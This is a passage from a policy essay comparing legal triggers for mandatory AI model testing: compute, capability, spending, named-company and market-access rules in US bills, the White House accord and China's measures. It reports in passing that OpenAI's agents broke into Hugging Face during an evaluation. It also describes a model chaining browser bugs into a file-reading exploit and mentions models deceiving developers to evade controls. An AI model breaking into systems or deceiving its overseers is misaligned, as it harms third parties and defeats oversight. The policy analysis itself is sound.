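Testing a published model can't keep it from criminals, but it can help defenders prepare. AISI found that on narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. When a closed model shows a new ability, a bank or hospital can use these figures to estimate how soon anyone could download a model with the same ability. AISI warns that the lag might differ for the large jumps in ability in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview about four months after Anthropic announced it, which suggests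 that the lag is still short.

Testers can also use a published model to find the flaws that criminals would find with it. Vonk describes how an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, which took less than an hour of the researcher's own time. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the bugs to the browser's maintainer. Attackers had access to the same model, so the benefit depended on who looked first and how fast the maintainer could release a fix.

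A bad test result can still change how businesses and agencies use the model. Cloud providers can stop offering it, agencies can exclude it from contracts, and companies that know they use it can add filters or switch to another model. Developers who built on it can have their derivatives tested. If the same company is about to release a stronger model, officials know which abilities to ask about while that model is still on the company's servers.

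## Laws, bills and accords that combine triggers

Every trigger misses some models that another would catch, so most rules use two or more conditions. Which models must be tested then depends largely on whether a model has to meet any one of the conditions or all of them.

Suppose a law covers a model if its training took more than $10^{26}$ FLOP or if it can finish the simulated network attack at least once in ten attempts. Kimi K3 is almost certainly below the compute threshold, but the law would cover it because of its one success. Such a law would also produce the false alarms of both conditions. For example, it would require a test for an enormous model that is very bad at hacking, because of the model's size.

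Suppose a law covers a model only if it is derived from Chinese weights and its maker used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Rio 3.5 Open meets the first condition, but the merge took almost no computation, so the law would exempt the city and the makers of thousands of other minor derivatives. It would also exempt anyone who turned Qwen into a good hacking tool with little computation.

If condition $i$ misses a share $m_i$ of dangerous models and wrongly catches a share $f_i$ of harmless ones, and the errors of the two conditions are unrelated, then

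$$m_{\text{any}} = m_1 m_2 \qquad f_{\text{any}} = 1-(1-f_1)(1-f_2)$$

$$m_{\text{all}} = 1-(1-m_1)(1-m_2) \qquad f_{\text{all}} = f_1 f_2$$

In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a capability screen misses 10% of the dangerous models and flags 5% of the rest. A second trigger, a compute threshold, misses 30% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| Rule | Dangerous models found | Missed | False alarms |
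|---|---|---|---|
| Capability screen alone | 18 | 2 | 49 |
| Compute threshold alone | 14 | 6 | 10 |
| Either condition | 19.4 | 0.6 | 58 |
| Both conditions | 12.6 | 7.4 | 0.5 |

In this example, the either-or rule seems worthwhile because it catches most of the dangerous models that would otherwise be missed, with nine more false alarms. In practice, though, the compute threshold and the screen make overlapping errors. A merged model that someone uploads without telling anyone escapes the threshold and, for a while, the screen.

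A rule that requires every condition is easier to evade than an either-or rule, because a developer can escape whichever condition is easiest to avoid instead of having to avoid them all. The White House's August framework has this weakness, since a developer can escape it by publishing a model's weights. California's heavier duties also apply only to developers that meet both a compute and a revenue condition, while the EU lets officials designate a model that falls below its compute threshold.

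### The bills before Congress

Three bills on frontier AI were under serious discussion in Washington at the start of December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Under each bill, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

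Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private bodies called independent verification organisations would do the checking. An understaffed agency would delay harmless models under MONITOR, because a model would stay off the market until it was approved. If a law only gave the agency a power to block releases, understaffing would instead let dangerous models through, because developers could go ahead unless the agency acted.

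Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It also relies on independent verification organisations but contains no binding federal safety standards, so the government could stop a model without having said in advance what would make it unacceptable. A developer might find this as hard to plan around as the classified cut-off in the current voluntary programme.

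The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against federal standards before internal use and before release. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also describes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Developers would be liable for harm their models cause to third parties through unintended actions.

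Testing before internal use is the most useful idea in the three bills. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of the company's own evaluations, and a trigger that applies only at release would not have covered that. SAFE could have applied earlier if an evaluation counts as deployment. If it doesn't, a company could avoid the requirement for months by describing its use of a dangerous model as testing.

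SAFE would also let CAISI go beyond testing finished models and require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to developing a model, and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim points out that CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. A regulator would monitor both compute and capability continuously, so it could issue an order to a developer well before the developer had a model to submit.

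Hashim thinks SAFE is the strongest of the bills but complains that most of it would take effect only after 18 months, which is a serious flaw. If the president signed it in January 2027, most of the duties would begin in July 2028. At its 2026 pace, Moonshot would release six more major models before then. The emergency powers would start almost at once, so for a year and a half the government could halt a model but would have no regular tests to help it decide which one.

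### Older drafts with exact thresholds

A law must define "frontier" or "advanced" with a number or a test before anyone can tell whether those terms cover K3. Proposals from earlier in this Congress show which numbers legislators have used.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Its only trigger is a compute threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP. Developers would have to submit any model above that threshold to a Department of Energy programme before putting it on the market. This is the plainest mandatory testing rule on offer, but like the state laws, it would almost certainly not cover K3.

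The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released in June 2026, adds the developer's size as a trigger. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's definitions largely follow the state laws, whose threshold is also $10^{26}$. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft is 269 pages long. The draft sets the threshold for large developers at $500 million in revenue and would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Fines could reach $1 million a day, far more than under the state laws.

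In July the same sponsors turned the draft's frontier provisions into the first FRONTIER Act. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said the bill tied coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments" so that it would reach only a handful of companies (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). BillTrack50's summary describes a top tier of "very large frontier developers", which have higher revenue and spending and would undergo continuing assessments by licensed verifiers.

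Spending is a better measure than revenue. A laboratory with billions from investors and no customers can build a dangerous model, and a revenue condition would miss it. But distillation and merging let developers avoid much of the spending, too. A spending condition would therefore tend to exempt the cheap, capable models that a compute threshold already misses, so combining the two does little to cover those models.

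The July bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Developers would have to report "critical safety incidents", such as the theft of a model's weights, a loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to get round controls. These categories fit closed models best, because nobody can steal weights that are free to download, and a developer has no way of knowing when someone else loses control of a copy.

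The bill would also have created a public registry of developers, with disclosure of their owners, as the essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains. This is a sensible use of origin because it would have let officials learn about a developer's foreign owners without making the owners' nationality decide whether the model needs a test.

The table sets the proposals side by side. The column on reach is partly inference from how each would work.

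| Proposal | Trigger | Likely reach | Who tests | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | A frontier model, before internal use or release | Mainly developers that can host federal evaluators; open weights and derivatives if the developer is one of them | Government evaluators | Commerce can block release; civil penalties |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Foreign, open and derivative models only if American distributors also need a licence | Independent verifiers | No licence, so no release |
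| FRONTIER Act (revised) | A frontier model; the July version also looked at revenue and research spending | Few foreign developers or makers of derivatives, if the size conditions remain | Independent verifiers | Commerce can block a dangerous model |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | About $10^{26}$ FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Open and closed models alike; small derivatives mostly escape the heavier duties | Independent verifiers | Fines of up to $1 million a day |
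| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | $10^{26}$ FLOP | Open and closed models alike; few Chinese models are large enough | Department of Energy | No release without taking part |

The most rigorous testing is the hardest for the United States to impose on foreign developers. SAFE's evaluators would work inside the company, and the Chinese government is unlikely to let American officials work in Moonshot's office. A private verifier would be more likely to get access, especially one from a third country. But if developers choose and pay their verifiers, the verifiers may compete by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. To limit this risk, the July FRONTIER bill included a provision for a Commerce official to license and oversee verifiers.

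Derivative models raise the question of who counts as the developer. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists definitions of both "material" and "substantial" modification, so the drafters were aware of the problem. Cursor's work on Kimi K2.5 would surely count as substantial modification. Removing a model's safeguards takes almost no computation, and would count only if the definition covered changes in the model's behaviour.

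### What can pass

Senate negotiators had a separate draft in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, had reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Hashim doesn't include the negotiators' draft among the three serious bills in December, so it has probably stalled.

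The House has been slow as well. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the floor by 17 September. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats take control of Congress that month, which should help Schiff and Trahan get a hearing, but they would still need President Trump's signature, and his executive order of June 2026 disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

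Disagreement over whether to override state law is the most likely obstacle to a deal. The July FRONTIER bill would have overridden many state rules on AI risk, but Trahan's revision would not. Obernolte, who led the July version, is not formally a sponsor of the revision, though he and Trahan are still talking. Only SAFE has a Republican sponsor, and even she wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards.

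### The White House accord

The administration has meanwhile used a much simpler trigger, a list of named companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI of every kind.) Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which the auditors will check against, are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

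A list of named companies is the easiest trigger to apply, because nobody has to count operations, trace a model's ancestry or run a benchmark. A company also can't avoid the trigger by publishing its models' weights. Meta and Nvidia are both on the list, though the August framework exempted their open models. But the accord applies to a company's controls as a whole, so an auditor who approves them in January may know nothing about a model the company finishes in June.

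The list of six leaves out every foreign developer, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France. It also leaves out some large American ones, including Microsoft, which signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, and Amazon, which makes its own models. Anysphere, which owns Cursor, would be covered only if SpaceX completes its reported purchase of the company and the commitments extend to subsidiaries. A start-up founded next year won't be on the list, however capable its model is.

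In September, before the accord, Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that volunteers weren't enough. He called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas, but wanted the law to require them of all companies. He has a point, because the companies most willing to sign are the ones with reputations to protect. But by early 2027 the accord will produce evidence of whether outside auditors can do this work at all, which none of the bills can offer yet.

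### China's registration system

China already has a compulsory system, triggered by the location of a service's users. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023, according to The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker*. They apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. They do not apply to a company or university that develops a model without offering it to that public.

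The security assessment and filing described earlier are compulsory for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Officials read this condition so broadly that nearly every public chatbot meets it, so it does little to narrow the first condition, though it seems to be written to do so. A business that only connects its app to a model another company has already filed can usually complete a simpler local registration. This resembles a rule for derivatives, and it spares officials from assessing the same model hundreds of times. It works because the original developer still controls what the model does.

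The measures regulate services, so publishing weights doesn't appear to trigger them. Moonshot would have to file because it runs a chatbot for the Chinese public, whether or not it published K3. A Chinese company that downloaded K3 and offered its own version to the public would also have to deal with the regulator. The system therefore has no step where officials check whether weights are safe to publish, though the draft export list could add one for some models.

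Foreign developers are not exempt. If an American company offered a chatbot to people in China without complying, the Cyberspace Administration could have other agencies block it. Using foreign weights is harder to classify. Under a February 2024 technical standard, providers who built on someone else's model were supposed to choose one already filed with the authorities, which would have ruled out an unfiled American model, even one with open weights.

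That standard listed 31 risks to assess, most of them about content, such as undermining socialist values, discrimination, and violations of privacy or copyright. Providers had to sample at least 1,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. They also had to show that the model refused at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set that it should answer. Limiting both improper answers and unnecessary refusals is good design, and American legislators could copy it.

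The system does very little to address catastrophic risk. The standard called for providers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or help someone write malware or make biological weapons, but it set no test for any of these. A model could pass by refusing the questions it was supposed to refuse, and nobody would measure what it could do once someone removed the refusals. K3 could have met every requirement and still have taken over the simulated network. Chinese developers who test for such abilities, as DeepSeek's new policy provides, do so voluntarily.

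### Market access

China's rule uses a market-access trigger, which is not one of the four main types. This trigger applies to any model offered to users in the country that makes the rule, regardless of the developer's nationality or where the model was trained. Governments regulate most dangerous products this way. For example, a car sold in the United States has to meet American safety standards whether it comes from Michigan or Japan.

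U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) defined a covered model by a combination of conditions, including that people in the United States could use it. The bill would have created a review office in the Commerce Department, but it lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks after the bill's introduction.

The trigger's main attraction is that it covers exactly the developers over whom the government has some leverage, because each has American users to lose. An origin trigger for China singles out companies that are hard to reach and exempts those that would have to comply. A rule that treats every developer alike is also easier to defend in trade disputes, because countries have promised not to treat imports worse than domestic goods. An American rule aimed only at Chinese models would need to rely on the national security exception.

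The rule is simple to apply to hosted models: if Moonshot wants to sell K3 to American customers from its own servers, it must submit K3 for testing or block those customers. For published weights, the rule must also define what counts as offering a model to Americans, because a developer who posts a file in Beijing can say it has not offered the model to Americans in particular. A workable solution from product-safety law is to put the duty on the importer. For K3, that would be the first American repository or cloud provider to carry the model, which would have to arrange a test or wait until another company had done so.

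Each importer would have an incentive to wait for a competitor to test a model, because it could then offer the same file without testing it. The government could avoid this by testing popular models itself. Importers also can't make Moonshot give them a model before publishing it. So for foreign open-weight models, a market-access rule would mostly lead to testing after release but before American companies adopt them.

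The market-access trigger alone would cover every chatbot on sale, so it needs a second condition to identify the dangerous ones. The table applies this section's rules to the five models, combining market access with the capability cut-off of one completed network attack in ten attempts.

| Model | Great American AI Act, heavier duties | White House accord | China's measures | US market access plus capability |
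|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | No | No | Yes, as a public service in China | Yes |
| Composer 2 | No | No, unless SpaceX's purchase brings it in | Only if offered to the public there | Depends on its score |
| Claude Fable 5 | Probably | Yes, through Anthropic | Only if offered to the public there | Almost certainly |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Probably not | Yes, through Meta | Only if offered to the public there | Depends on its score |
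| Rio 3.5 Open | No | No | Only if offered to the public there | Depends on its score, once an American host carries it |

Requiring both conditions would also exempt a company that keeps a powerful model for its own use, because it offers the model to nobody. The rule would therefore need SAFE's condition on internal deployment as an alternative. Some developers will also withhold good models from countries whose tests are slow. The United States can probably impose a month's wait without losing access to models, because few developers would give up American customers, but a small country that did so alone might get the models late or not at all.
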